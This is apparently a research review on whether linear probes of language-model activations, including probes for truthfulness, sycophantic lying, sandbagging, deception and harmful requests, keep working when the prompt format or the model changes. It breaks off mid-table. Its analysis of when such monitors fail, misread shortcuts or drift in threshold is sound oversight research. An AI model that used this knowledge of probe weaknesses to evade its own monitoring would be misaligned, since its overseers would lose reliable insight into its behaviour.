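In Opiełka and colleagues' experiments, the heads with the largest effect on the model's answers were among the most dependent on format. A probe placed on such heads, on the reasonable grounds that they carry the information the model uses, may therefore transfer poorly to a new format. Heads chosen for stability would probably give a probe that transfers better, but its readings might be less closely tied to what the model does. This trade-off doesn't seem to be absolute, since the heads that Yang and colleagues describe are largely stable and also influence the answer.

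The probes that Bakker and Louizos transferred between models may be an example. Their scores were slightly lower but steadier, as one would expect from a weaker but more stable signal.

Yang and colleagues' results also suggest that a format can change the strength of a signal without changing its direction. Suppose positive and negative examples differ by 2 units along some direction in one format and by 0.5 in another, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A probe that reads this direction has an AUROC of 0.92 in the first format and 0.64 in the second. No other linear probe could do better in either format, so the drop comes from the weaker signal, not from overfitting or a rotation. A clearer prompt might strengthen the signal.

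These findings may not carry over directly to probes for truth or evaluation awareness. The model has to infer a task such as "give the antonym" from the prompt before it can answer, but it can respond to a statement without working out whether the statement is true. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* proposes a similar arrangement for truth, though, with general directions alongside domain-specific ones. The format changes in all these studies were also large, such as replacing examples with instructions or open questions with lettered options. None isolated a change of separator, casing or spacing, so they don't show whether such small changes alter the mix of signals.

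## Can a probe retrained in the new format still read the concept?

When a probe fails in a new format, a researcher can train another probe on activations from that format, as Haller and colleagues did with their altered text, to see whether those activations still predict the label.

This test compares three scores. As an invented example, suppose a probe for truth has an AUROC of 0.96 in format A, where it was trained, and 0.70 when transferred to format B. A new probe trained and tested in format B has an AUROC of 0.90. The total loss of 0.26 splits into two parts:

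0.96 − 0.70 = (0.96 − 0.90) + (0.90 − 0.70) = 0.06 + 0.20.

Retraining recovers 0.20 of the lost AUROC but not the other 0.06. The obvious explanations for the 0.06 are that the concept is weaker in format B or that the model now misjudges some statements. The 0.20 could come from a rotation, a shortcut that worked only in format A, or a probe that relied too much on an encoding specific to format A. An offset contributes to neither part, since it doesn't affect AUROC within a format.

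### Why the recovered loss stays ambiguous

A model can produce the same three scores whether or not its representation changed. If activations vary around their class averages with a standard deviation of 1 along each axis, the AUROC is Φ(*d*/√2), where *d* is the distance between the two averages along the probe's direction and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

In a rotating model, true and false statements are 2.48 apart along one axis in format A. In format B they are 0.74 apart along that axis and 1.65 apart along a perpendicular one. The direction that separates them has turned by about 66 degrees, and the total distance between them has shrunk to 1.81.

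In a shortcut model, true and false statements are 1.81 apart along the first axis in both formats. In format A, a shortcut also separates them by 1.69 along the perpendicular axis. In format B, the shortcut no longer predicts the label and varies more, with a standard deviation of 2.4. If each probe's weights are the difference between the class averages, both models give an AUROC of 0.96 for the format A probe in format A, 0.70 for the same probe in format B, and 0.90 for a probe retrained in format B.

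In the shortcut model, the concept is equally readable in both formats, so even the 0.06 is the advantage that the shortcut gave the original probe in format A, not a weakening of the concept. The unrecovered share of the loss also depends on the scale. It is 23% in AUROC but 39% in distance, because AUROC compresses differences near 1.

Bakker and Louizos report scores of this kind for a change of model instead of format. On two-option TruthfulQA, anchored probes averaged an AUROC of 0.891 when trained on the model they were tested on and 0.725 when transferred from other models. On two-option MMLU, the scores were 0.962 and 0.959. The TruthfulQA labels were still easy to read in each model, so retraining would recover nearly all of the loss on that dataset.

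### Reading the wrong token

Changing the format often changes which token a probe reads, and a concept can be much easier to read at one token than at another. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) measured this difference in four Mistral and Llama 3 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They had the models answer questions from ten datasets without limiting the length of the answers, and trained linear probes to predict whether each answer was correct. For each token position, they chose the layer that worked best on validation data.

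The table gives the AUROC for the instruction-tuned models on TriviaQA (general knowledge), Winobias (sentences that test gender stereotypes) and maths problems. The exact answer is the part of the response that determines whether the response is correct, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut.

| Token the probe read | Mistral, TriviaQA | Mistral, Winobias | Mistral, maths | Llama 3, TriviaQA | Llama 3, Winobias | Llama 3, maths |
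|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Last token of the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

For Mistral on maths, moving the probe from the exact answer to the end of the response lowered its score by 0.18, three times the unrecovered loss in the invented example. Orgad and colleagues did not vary the prompt format, but a format that asks for a full sentence instead of one word would move the answer away from the end of the response. A probe that always reads the last token would then score lower even after retraining, although the model encodes correctness as well as before.

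*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026), a later study of 12 models and four question-answering datasets, suggests one reason why position matters. It proposes that information about truthfulness travels by two routes, one that depends on the question and one that draws on the generated answer itself. The experimenters blocked attention to the question's key tokens and recorded how the probe's predictions changed. If this is right, a new layout for the question might weaken the signal that depends on the question but leave the signal from the answer intact.

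Orgad and colleagues also found that their probes transferred only between tasks that need similar skills, and concluded that models encode several notions of truth. Probes trained on each task worked on that task, so retraining again recovers the loss. A single notion of truth combined with dataset-specific features could produce the same pattern.

### Reading the wrong layer

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) tracked probe scores for four concepts through the layers of Gemma-2-2B. Truthfulness was strongest in the middle of the network, while toxicity and sentiment became clear in later layers. The score for reasoning fell below its starting value between layers 6 and 14 and recovered at layer 15, so probing only layer 10 would have given a misleading impression.

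These differences are between concepts, not formats, but Poulis and colleagues observed delayed emergence for truth as well. A researcher who picks the best layer in format A and keeps it for format B, as Haller and colleagues did with their altered text, may therefore mistake later emergence for a weaker representation. Searching all the layers separately in each format avoids this mistake. The search should use validation data, because the best of many layers looks good partly by luck.

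### Damaged content and small training sets

Character edits and mistranslations can change a statement's meaning as well as its format, leaving it with the wrong label. Haller and colleagues treated up to five random character edits as preserving meaning, but one edit can turn the year 1912 into 1913, making a true statement false while it is still labeled "true".

Suppose such damage makes a fraction *r* of the true statements false and leaves the false ones false. A probe that tracks the actual truth as well as before gives the damaged statements the same scores as false ones, so they outrank a false statement only half of the time. The AUROC falls from 0.96 to

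(1 − *r*) × 0.96 + *r* × 0.5,

which is 0.90 when *r* is 13%. Damage to about one true statement in eight would therefore account for the whole 0.06, with no change in how the model represents truth. Separators, casing and spacing rarely do this much harm, though a hyphen before a number can read as a minus sign. With typos and translations, someone has to check the altered statements and relabel or drop those whose truth value changed.

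A shortage of examples also lowers a retrained score. Take a probe whose weights are the difference between the class averages, estimated from *n* examples per class. If activations have *D* coordinates with a standard deviation of 1, sampling error adds a random vector with a squared length of about 2*D*/*n* to the weights. The distance that the probe achieves on new examples falls from the true distance *δ* to roughly

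*δ*² / √(*δ*² + 2*D*/*n*).

With 1,000 coordinates and a true distance of 3, the same representation gives an AUROC of 0.97 when the probe is trained on 1,000 examples per class, but 0.88 when it is trained on 100. Real probes usually limit this error by penalising large weights, but they don't eliminate it.

Sampling error may explain why, in Bao and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on plain statements generally beat probes trained on the MMLU questions. When this happens, the retrained score understates what a linear probe could read. A fair comparison uses the same number of examples in both formats and checks whether the score still rises with more examples.

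### Signals that a linear probe misses

The concept may also survive in a form that no linear probe can read. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) compared linear probes to a small neural network with one hidden layer. The probes use activations from the end of the prompt, before the model starts to answer, to predict whether it will succeed.

The clearest case is GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with three settings for how much it reasons. For the table's AUROC columns, the probes predicted whether the most common of five answers would be correct, and the scores are averages over three sets of maths problems. For the last two columns, the probes predicted the model's success rate on problems from a school maths competition, and the scores are Spearman correlations, which measure how well the predicted and actual rankings agree.

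| Reasoning | Maths problems solved | Linear, AUROC | Non-linear, AUROC | Linear, correlation | Non-linear, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The linear probe lost 0.14 AUROC between low and high reasoning. At high reasoning, the non-linear probe scored 0.76 and the linear probe 0.64, so the non-linear probe recovered most of that loss. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that extended reasoning leaves the signal in place but makes it less linearly separable. If a new prompt format did the same, a researcher using only linear probes would wrongly conclude that the concept had weakened.

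The evidence for this recovery is fragile, though. One of the three maths sets, AIME 2025, has only 30 problems, and the model solved 93.3% of them at high reasoning, so it failed on only two. Each failure determines half of the AUROC on that set and so a sixth of the three-set average. If the linear probe ranked one failure above all the successes and the non-linear probe ranked it below them, that alone would make their averages differ by 0.17, more than the observed 0.12. The non-linear probe was also slightly worse than the linear one at medium reasoning, so there is no steady trend.

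The non-linear probe's correlation of 0.11 on success rates points to the opposite conclusion. Lugoloobi and colleagues think that this signal may have become less accessible, but a small training set is another possible cause. The probes for success rates had 640 training examples, compared with 6,000 on MATH and 4,784 on GSM8K, the two larger datasets used for the AUROC scores. On a coding benchmark with 458 training examples, the non-linear probe did worse than the linear probe in all six comparisons. Non-linear probes have many more weights to fit, so they're more likely to fail for lack of data.

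The label changes too, because "the model will succeed" means something different when the model reasons for longer. The failures that remain with longer reasoning may be harder to predict from the prompt alone, regardless of how the model represents the concept.

### High scores from a new shortcut

A high retrained score can also mislead, because a new probe can learn a new shortcut. Suppose format B is a multiple-choice layout in which the correct option is usually the longest. A probe trained on this format could score 0.90 by detecting option length, even if the model no longer encoded truth in a readable way.

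Activations contain enough information for such shortcuts. In *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), a linear classifier could identify at every layer which of five categories of system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's message) the model had received, although the overall geometry of the activations changed only at certain layers. The data combined 100 queries with 19 system prompts, so the classifier may have learned to recognise individual prompts, unless the cross-validation kept each prompt in a single fold. In either case, a retrained probe could use the prompt's wording if it correlated with the label.

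A common check is to shuffle the labels at random and see whether the probe still does well. Sahoo and colleagues ran this test with 5,000 shuffles, and their probe for kinds of reasoning passed with *p* < 0.0002, even though its labels exactly matched the source of the questions. Shuffling breaks the labels' link to a shortcut as well as their link to the concept, so the test can rule out chance but not a shortcut.

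Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a more informative control in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their main task was to label each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each distinct word one of the 45 labels at random and kept that label wherever the word appeared. A probe can succeed at the control task only by identifying the word and memorising its label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

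| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All four probes look equally good on the real task, but the large non-linear one could have reached its score mostly by memorising words. So when a linear probe scores low, a higher score from a non-linear probe is limited evidence that the model encodes the concept, because a more flexible probe can do better without the model encoding anything more. Training on fewer examples made the part-of-speech probes more selective, but considerably lowered accuracy on another task, predicting the grammatical links between words.

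Hewitt and Liang also showed that accuracy and selectivity can rank two layers differently. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). The probe may be more accurate on the first layer because words are easier to identify there. The same could happen with two prompt formats if one makes individual statements easier to recognise.

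Some researchers dispute the design of control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the control task, so the best strategy there is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that the probe alone is responsible for success on random labels. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on such a task, which would make it the least selective method, although other tests suggested the opposite. If the probe alone were responsible, it should have learned the task from any activations. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead counting the bits needed to transmit the labels given the activations, so that a probe that needs many examples or complicated weights scores worse even without a separate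 control task.

For prompt formats, selectivity has a more basic limitation in that it measures memorisation and not shortcuts. A probe that reads the length of the correct option would score near chance on the control, because length doesn't help predict random labels, and so it would look highly selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, is therefore too generous in describing high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property.

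A newer version of the control addresses this by building the suspected shortcut into its labels. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning recovers the correct answer. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting the position. One control gives all activations from a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recognising the position. Another shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position, so position predicts the labels as well as before but nothing else in the activations does.

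The real probes beat this within-position control in all 50 cases at the main layers. Their average AUROC advantage was 0.284 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 for Qwen2.5-7B. The same idea would work for a truth probe retrained in a multiple-choice format. The researcher would group the statements by option length, shuffle the labels within each group, and train a control probe on the result. Any advantage of the real probe over the control must come from something other than length. The method controls only for shortcuts the researcher has thought of.

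### Changing only the separator

No published study seems to have varied only separators, casing or spacing and retrained a probe for truth or a similar concept in each format. The closest is an appendix to Hiraoka and Inui (2025), *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*. They gave four models with about 7 billion parameters a few examples of words spelled out with spaces ("h e l l o"), followed by a new word. At every layer, they trained non-linear probes to predict the next letter from the activation at the token before it. They trained on 90% of the words, tested on the other 10%, and repeated this ten times.

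In three of the models, accuracy was fairly high in the early layers, dipped in the middle and then rose sharply at what Hiraoka and Inui call a breakthrough layer, which for LLaMA3-8B was a little before the halfway point. In Amber-6.7B, which was the least accurate at spelling, the rise was smaller. Hiraoka and Inui then replaced the spaces with slashes ("/h/e/l/l/o/") and repeated the procedure. The curves had a similar shape, and the breakthrough came at about the same layer.

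This suggests that a change of separator need not hide information or delay it, but it is weak evidence about other concepts. Hiraoka and Inui show the comparison only in graphs, without scores. The slashes also removed the leading space from the letter tokens and changed which token the probe read. The next letter is what the model is about to write, so probes in the late layers may be reading its output. Hiraoka and Inui also did not test a probe trained with one separator on the other, so the experiment shows how well a retrained probe does but not how much performance retraining would have to recover.

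Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, made larger changes to both wording and layout. They compared ten minimal prompts with ten that state the task and the possible labels, on film reviews, news topics and MMLU. With the minimal prompts, the base version of LLaMA-3.1-8B averaged 69.2% accuracy on the reviews and 43.6% on MMLU. With instructions it averaged 85.4% and 57.0%, though on news topics the instructions lowered accuracy in all three base models. The missing instructions affected linear probes on intermediate layers only marginally, and the problems appeared mainly in the final layers.

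Their result seems to conflict with the steep declines that Haller and colleagues found, perhaps because the two studies altered different things. Pecher and colleagues changed only the text around the review or question, whereas Haller and colleagues altered the statement whose truth they wanted to read. A probe can also pick up sentiment from an intact review whether or not the model has identified classification as the task. The evidence so far suggests that when only the template changes, a retrained probe recovers all but a small part of the loss.

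## Does one direction carry the concept in every format?

Retraining a probe on a new format can show that a concept is still readable there, but not whether the model encodes it along the same direction as before. Researchers can test this by applying each format's probe to the other format, measuring the angle between the two probes' weight vectors, and training a single probe on examples from both formats.

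If one direction carries the concept in every format, a probe trained on any one format should work on the others, the angles between the probes' directions should be small, and a single probe trained on all the formats should do about as well as separate probes. Results rarely meet all three conditions, and a mixed result can fit both an overfitted probe and a changed representation.

### An example with two formats

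The activations in this constructed example have two coordinates. In format A, the average positive example is at (0.6, 0.8) and the average negative one at (−0.6, −0.8). In format B, the averages are at (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8). Individual examples scatter around them with a standard deviation of 1 along each axis.

The class averages are 2 units apart in both formats, so by the formula from the retraining test, a probe trained and tested in the same format has an AUROC of Φ(2/√2) = 0.92. The format A probe has the weights (0.6, 0.8). In format B, it gives the average positive example a score of 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.8 = −0.28 and the average negative example a score of +0.28. The positive score minus the negative score is −0.56, so the probe's AUROC in format B is Φ(−0.56/√2) = 0.35. The format B probe has the same AUROC in format A. The cosine similarity of the two weight vectors is −0.28,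 which corresponds to an angle of 106 degrees.

A pooled probe trained on equal numbers of examples from both formats uses the difference between the overall class averages. The second coordinates cancel, so the probe uses only the first axis, along which the averages are 1.2 apart.

| Probe | AUROC in format A | AUROC in format B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in format A | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| Trained in format B | 0.35 | 0.92 |
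| Pooled (first axis) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Second axis, with format A's sign | 0.87 | 0.13 |

The format A probe failed in format B both because of how it weighted two axes and because the model's representation changed. The model encodes the concept identically in both formats along the first axis, but the encoding along the second axis is reversed in format B, and the probe gave more weight to the second axis. The training was still sound, since leaving out the second axis would lower the probe's AUROC in format A from 0.92 to 0.80.

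Suppose format C adds an offset to the same example, moving every format A activation 1.5 units along the format A probe's direction. The average negative example now scores +0.5 instead of −1, and the average positive example scores 2.5 instead of 1. The ranking is unchanged, so the AUROC is still 0.92, but the share of negative examples above the threshold of 0 rises from 16% to 69%.

Moving the threshold to 1.5 repairs the probe. If the two classes are equally common, 1.5 is the average score of a batch of format C examples, so the threshold can be found without labels. If only 10% of the batch is positive, the average is 0.7, and 42% of negative examples would score above a threshold set there.

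### Transfer in both directions

In the two-format example, probes trained on either format fail equally badly on the other. When only one of them fails, that asymmetry is informative. The retraining test gave identical scores for its two constructed models, one with a rotated concept and one with a shortcut.

Applying the format B probe to format A distinguishes the two models. The probe scores 0.76 in the rotating model because its direction only partly matches the one that model uses in format A. In the shortcut model it scores 0.90, as high as in format B, because it reads only the concept, which is equally readable in both formats.

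Such an asymmetry shows that the format A probe learned something extra that doesn't help in format B. This could be a shortcut, such as word frequency, or a second, genuine encoding of the concept that occurs only in format A, much as function vectors occur alongside the more stable concept vectors. The scores would be the same in both cases. Testing the format A probe on new topics and sources within format A would help tell these cases apart. A shortcut should stop predicting the label when the material changes, whereas a genuine encoding should still work.

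### What a pooled probe can show

A high score for a pooled probe looks like evidence that the formats share a direction. With only two formats, it is weak evidence. Let *u*_A and *u*_B be the vectors from the midpoint between the classes to the positive average in each format. As with the affirmative and negated statements discussed earlier, the two vectors can be written as

*u*_A = *s* + *t* and *u*_B = *s* − *t*,

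where *s* = (*u*_A + *u*_B)/2 is a shared part and *t* = (*u*_A − *u*_B)/2 is a part whose sign depends on the format. In the two-format example, *s* = (0.6, 0) and *t* = (0, 0.8). If *u*_A and *u*_B are equally long, their cosine similarity is

(|*s*|² − |*t*|²) / (|*s*|² + |*t*|²) = (0.36 − 0.64) / 1 = −0.28.

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, use the same decomposition to study how networks come to encode a concept similarly in different contexts, such as the shape of red objects and of blue ones. They show that if scores are roughly normal and the threshold lies midway between the new context's class averages, a transferred probe's error rate is approximately

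Φ(−(distance between the class averages / 2*σ*) × cosine similarity),

where *σ* is the scatter of the scores. For the format A probe in format B, this gives Φ(0.28), or 61% errors.

In one image network, the cosine similarity between the directions rose and fell during training and levelled off well below 1, so partial alignment can be an ordinary result of training. Removing nonlinear steps from Gemma 4 and from an image model made the directions more similar and improved probe transfer. The similarity therefore depends partly on where in the network a researcher measures it.

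Suppose instead that the two formats encode the concept along orthogonal directions, with the classes at ±(1, 0) in format A and ±(0, 1) in format B. A probe trained on either format then has an AUROC of 0.50 on the other. A pooled probe weights the two axes equally and has an AUROC of 0.84 in each format, which is higher than the 0.80 in the example with a shared axis. The decomposition still gives these formats a shared part, (0.5, 0.5). With two formats, "separate encodings" and "a shared encoding plus a format-dependent one" describe the same geometry.

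A third format can distinguish a shared axis from separate encodings. If its class averages are also 1.2 apart along the shared axis, the pooled probe from the first two formats will score 0.80 on it without training on it. If it has a separate encoding, the same kind of probe will score 0.50. A researcher should therefore train the pooled probe on several formats and test it on one that was left out. Devbunova's pooled probe for evaluation awareness was not tested this way, because all four kinds of test prompt also occurred in its training data.

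Pooling more formats does not remove the need for this test, because a pooled probe can score well even when each format uses a separate direction. In the unit-noise example, if *K* formats use perpendicular directions, the pooled AUROC is Φ(√(2/*K*)), which is 0.76 for four formats and 0.67 for ten. If the classes are 20 standard deviations apart instead of 2, the pooled AUROC for ten formats is above 0.999.

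This matters for *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, in which a probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them. The paper takes that result as confirmation that general truth directions exist. It also reports a test closer to leaving out a format. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on four kinds of true and false statements had an AUROC of only 0.62 on sycophantic lying, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base model, before it was trained as an assistant. The pooled probe did well on sycophantic lying, but its training data included examples of it.

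The paper provides better evidence by removing directions from the activations. It first trained on all the domains together to extract several perpendicular directions, the best of which classified 85% to 100% of examples correctly, depending on the domain. It then removed such shared directions and trained probes on one domain at a time. These probes still did well on their own domain but were near chance on the others. So some directions are much more general than others, even if a general direction is only a combination of specific ones.

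The paper's steering experiment suggests that the general direction could be a sum of domain-specific ones, only some of which influence answers. In a smaller Llama model answering factual questions, adding domain-specific directions increased the difference in log-probability between correct and wrong answers by 0.05 on average, while adding the general direction reduced it by 0.07. Such a sum could still be useful for monitoring. However, the effects are small, and the test covered only factual questions, so it may have favoured the directions trained on facts.

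### Bare sentences and direct questions

Poulis and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether the truth direction changes with the prompt. They tested the bare format, the question format and three other templates that ask the model to assess a statement. For simple sentences about cities, their negations and pairs of such sentences, the direction from bare text was nearly perpendicular to those from the instructed templates. The directions from the instructed templates were very similar to one another, despite the templates' different wording.

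Sampling noise alone is unlikely to explain this contrast. Probes fitted to about a thousand examples have noisy weights, which lowers the cosine similarity between any two probes. But the same noise should also have lowered the similarity among probes for the instructed templates.

Poulis and colleagues also measured how well probes trained on bare text worked in the question format. The loss depended on both the task and the layer. Probes for arithmetic lost only some accuracy. Their largest drop was at layer 12 for sums with one operation, where the AUROC was only about 0.65 even on bare text. Probes for single facts and negations dropped sharply at some layers but not at others. Probes for statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", showed a large and consistent drop.

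Part of the gap for counting may come from a weaker representation, because the question format also delayed or reduced the scores of probes trained and tested on questions in the harder counting tasks. The transfer test only applied bare-text probes to questions. Applying the question-format probes to bare text would show whether the loss is symmetric, as in a rotation, or occurs mostly when moving from one format to the other.

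In some respects, the question format made the truth signal more uniform across tasks. At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on two-operation arithmetic transferred weakly to simple facts in the bare format, but its AUROC on the same facts averaged 0.96 with instructions. For one-operation arithmetic, the average rose from 0.96 to 1.0. In the Gemma models, transfer improved mainly from counting tasks to simple facts. Transfer between tasks should have got worse if the instructions had merely disturbed the representation of truth.

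More plausibly, the question changes the model's task. In the bare format, the probe reads the full stop after a sentence the model doesn't particularly need to evaluate, whereas in the question format it reads the colon after "Answer:", where the model is about to answer. A direction for "the answer is yes" could work equally well for arithmetic and geography, and it would be similar for any wording that asks for a verdict. That would explain the alignment among instructed templates and the improved transfer between tasks.

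Poulis and colleagues ran two controls with the same number of tokens as the question format, both ending in "Answer:". One begins with a meaningless string, "Green table running bright.", and the other with a neutral instruction, "Read the following sentence." With the meaningless string, the truth signal emerged across the layers much as it did for bare text, so neither the extra tokens nor the final "Answer:" is enough to reproduce the effect of the question. The neutral instruction changed where the signal emerged but did not improve transfer between tasks as the question did.

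These controls suggest that the request matters much more than the extra text. They are indirect evidence about rotation because they measure how well probes score in their own format and how well they transfer between tasks. A direct test would apply the probe trained on bare text to sentences with the meaningless prefix. If it worked there but failed in the question format, the change of task would be the likely cause of the failure.

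A new separator or capital letter gives the model no reason to process a statement differently, so a probe that fails after such a change has either learned a shortcut or exposed a fragile representation. Asking for a verdict changes the task, which is a good reason to process the statement differently, so a probe's failure then need not imply either problem. The high similarity among differently worded instructions suggests that smaller changes, such as swapping a colon for a dash, would rotate the truth direction very little as long as the request stays the same. Consistent with this, when Poulis and colleagues replaced the final colon with a full stop, their results held in the layers where the truth signal emerges.

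### Why the angle can mislead

The probes for simple facts still worked at many layers in the new format, even though the directions for the two formats were nearly perpendicular. How much an angle lowers AUROC depends on how far apart the classes are. If the scatter is the same in all directions, a probe at an angle *θ* from the new format's direction keeps a fraction cos *θ* of the distance between the class averages. The table gives the resulting AUROC for two distances, measured in standard deviations.

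| Angle between directions | AUROC, classes 2 apart | AUROC, classes 20 apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 17° | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 35° | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 60° | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| 80° | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| 85° | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| 90° | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 106° | 0.35 | 0.00 |

When classes are well separated, a rotation of 80 degrees barely reduces a probe's accuracy, but a few more degrees can ruin it. Distances of 20 between classes are realistic for some data. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) estimates distances above 20 along the best direction for all of its tasks. Estimates made in thousands of dimensions from limited data tend to be too high, but the classes are probably still far apart.

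The cosine similarity can also be low because probes differ in ways that barely affect their scores. Suppose the class means are 2 apart along one axis, where the standard deviation is 1, and activations hardly vary along two other axes, where it is 0.05. Probes with weights (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0.1, an angle of 84 degrees. But their large weights multiply numbers close to zero, so they give nearly the same score to every example, and both have an AUROC of 0.92.

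A probe can also perform poorly despite a small angle to the best probe. For example, a probe with weights (1, 0.2) has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the best probe, (1, 0). If a new format makes activations vary ten times as much along the second axis, the 0.2 weight on that axis adds enough noise to lower the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.74.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* therefore uses a cosine similarity weighted by the covariance of the test data. For two weight vectors *u* and *v* and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much activations vary and vary together in each coordinate, it is

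*u* · Σ*v* / √((*u* · Σ*u*)(*v* · Σ*v*)).

This equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the same examples. For the probes with weights (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3), it is 0.99, while their ordinary cosine similarity is 0.1. For the format A and format B probes in the two-format example, it is −0.38 on format B.

Across pairs of truth datasets, this weighted measure explained 98% of the variation in transferred AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity, which was near zero for most pairs of domains. For example, ordinary cosine similarity did not distinguish a probe for definitional truths that had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical truths from a probe for sycophantic lying that had an AUROC of only 0.60 on definitional truths. Activations varied substantially along fewer than about 200 of 8,192 directions, so most of the terms in the ordinary cosine similarity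 were nearly irrelevant.

Ying and colleagues repeated the comparison with three models and 24 datasets on truth, gender and general language tasks. The R² for weighted cosine similarity was at least 0.93 in every condition, while the R² for ordinary cosine similarity fell as low as 0.06. To explain this, they proved that if the classes are equally common and the scores are normally distributed, both the weighted cosine similarity and the AUROC depend on how far apart the probe puts the two classes relative to the scatter of its scores. The two measures follow similar curves, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line.

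The relationship weakens when one class is much rarer, when the classes are close together, or when the reference direction is the plain difference between class averages. R² fell to 0.79 in that last case, and many studies of concept directions use that difference.

"Predicts" overstates this result, because computing the measure requires labelled examples from the new format, and a researcher who has those can measure the old probe's AUROC directly. The proof also shows that the weighted cosine similarity is nearly the transferred score in another form, so it is not an independent test of whether the representation rotated. If the old probe relied on a shortcut that fails in the new format, the weighted similarity will be low even if the concept's direction has not moved.

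### Rotations that leave the ranking intact

Comparing related models tests how much rotation a probe can withstand. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. He then applied the probes unchanged to two models derived from each base model, a chat model and a reasoning model fine-tuned on text from a stronger model. All the models in a family received the same tokens, so the prompt format was constant.

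The direction from the average safe request to the average unsafe one rotated by 17 to 35 degrees between the base model and its successors. On XSTest, where both safe and unsafe requests contain alarming words, the transferred probes' AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027. On prompts from OR-Bench, which Tsatsos did not use for training, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053. The angle of rotation had no clear relation to the change in AUROC.

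These small losses match the angle table, where a rotation of 35 degrees causes a loss of only about 0.04 even when the classes are 2 apart. On the reasoning models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the distance between classes that a probe trained on the successor achieved, somewhat more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the angles. Part of the rotation was probably in directions that hardly affect the probes' output. Tsatsos calls this finding exploratory because it rests on four model families.

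He also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". These directions rotated by similar amounts under the fine-tuning that produced the reasoning models. A rotation between two sets of activations therefore doesn't by itself show that the model treats the concept differently. The same control would be useful for prompt formats. If a new template rotated the directions for truth and sentence length by 40 degrees each, it would have altered the activations in general rather than the representation of truth in particular.

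Thresholds were much less stable than rankings. When Tsatsos set each base model's threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, that threshold caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts, because those prompts received lower scores. Rotation can't be the cause, since this comparison uses the same model for both datasets.

Changing the model may also have shifted the scores. At the default threshold, the base models' probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful. Applied to the reasoning models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of them. AUROC on OR-Bench changed by at most 0.042 between these models, so the increase is more likely due to an offset in the scores than to worse ranking. A monitor with a fixed threshold would still raise considerably more false alarms.

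### Finding the part that transfers

Pooling finds a shared direction by training on several formats. Another approach trains on the original data but restricts which parts of the activations the probe can use. In the two-format example, a format A probe restricted to the first axis would score 0.80 in format B instead of 0.35. However, it is hard to know which axis to keep.

Yoo and Skapars (ICML 2026 workshop), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried this with probes for deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained the probes on dialogues in which a model plays a role that may involve lying, then tested them on two datasets about insider trading and one about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

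They first computed the principal components of the roleplaying activations, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them, and kept the top 100. They then built a subset one component at a time. At each step, they tried adding each remaining component, trained a probe on the roleplaying data using the resulting subset, and kept the component that most improved the AUROC on the new dataset. They stopped when no addition improved it by more than 0.001. The subsets had between 8 and 15 components on average.

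| Probe trained on roleplaying data | Insider trading (Report) | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
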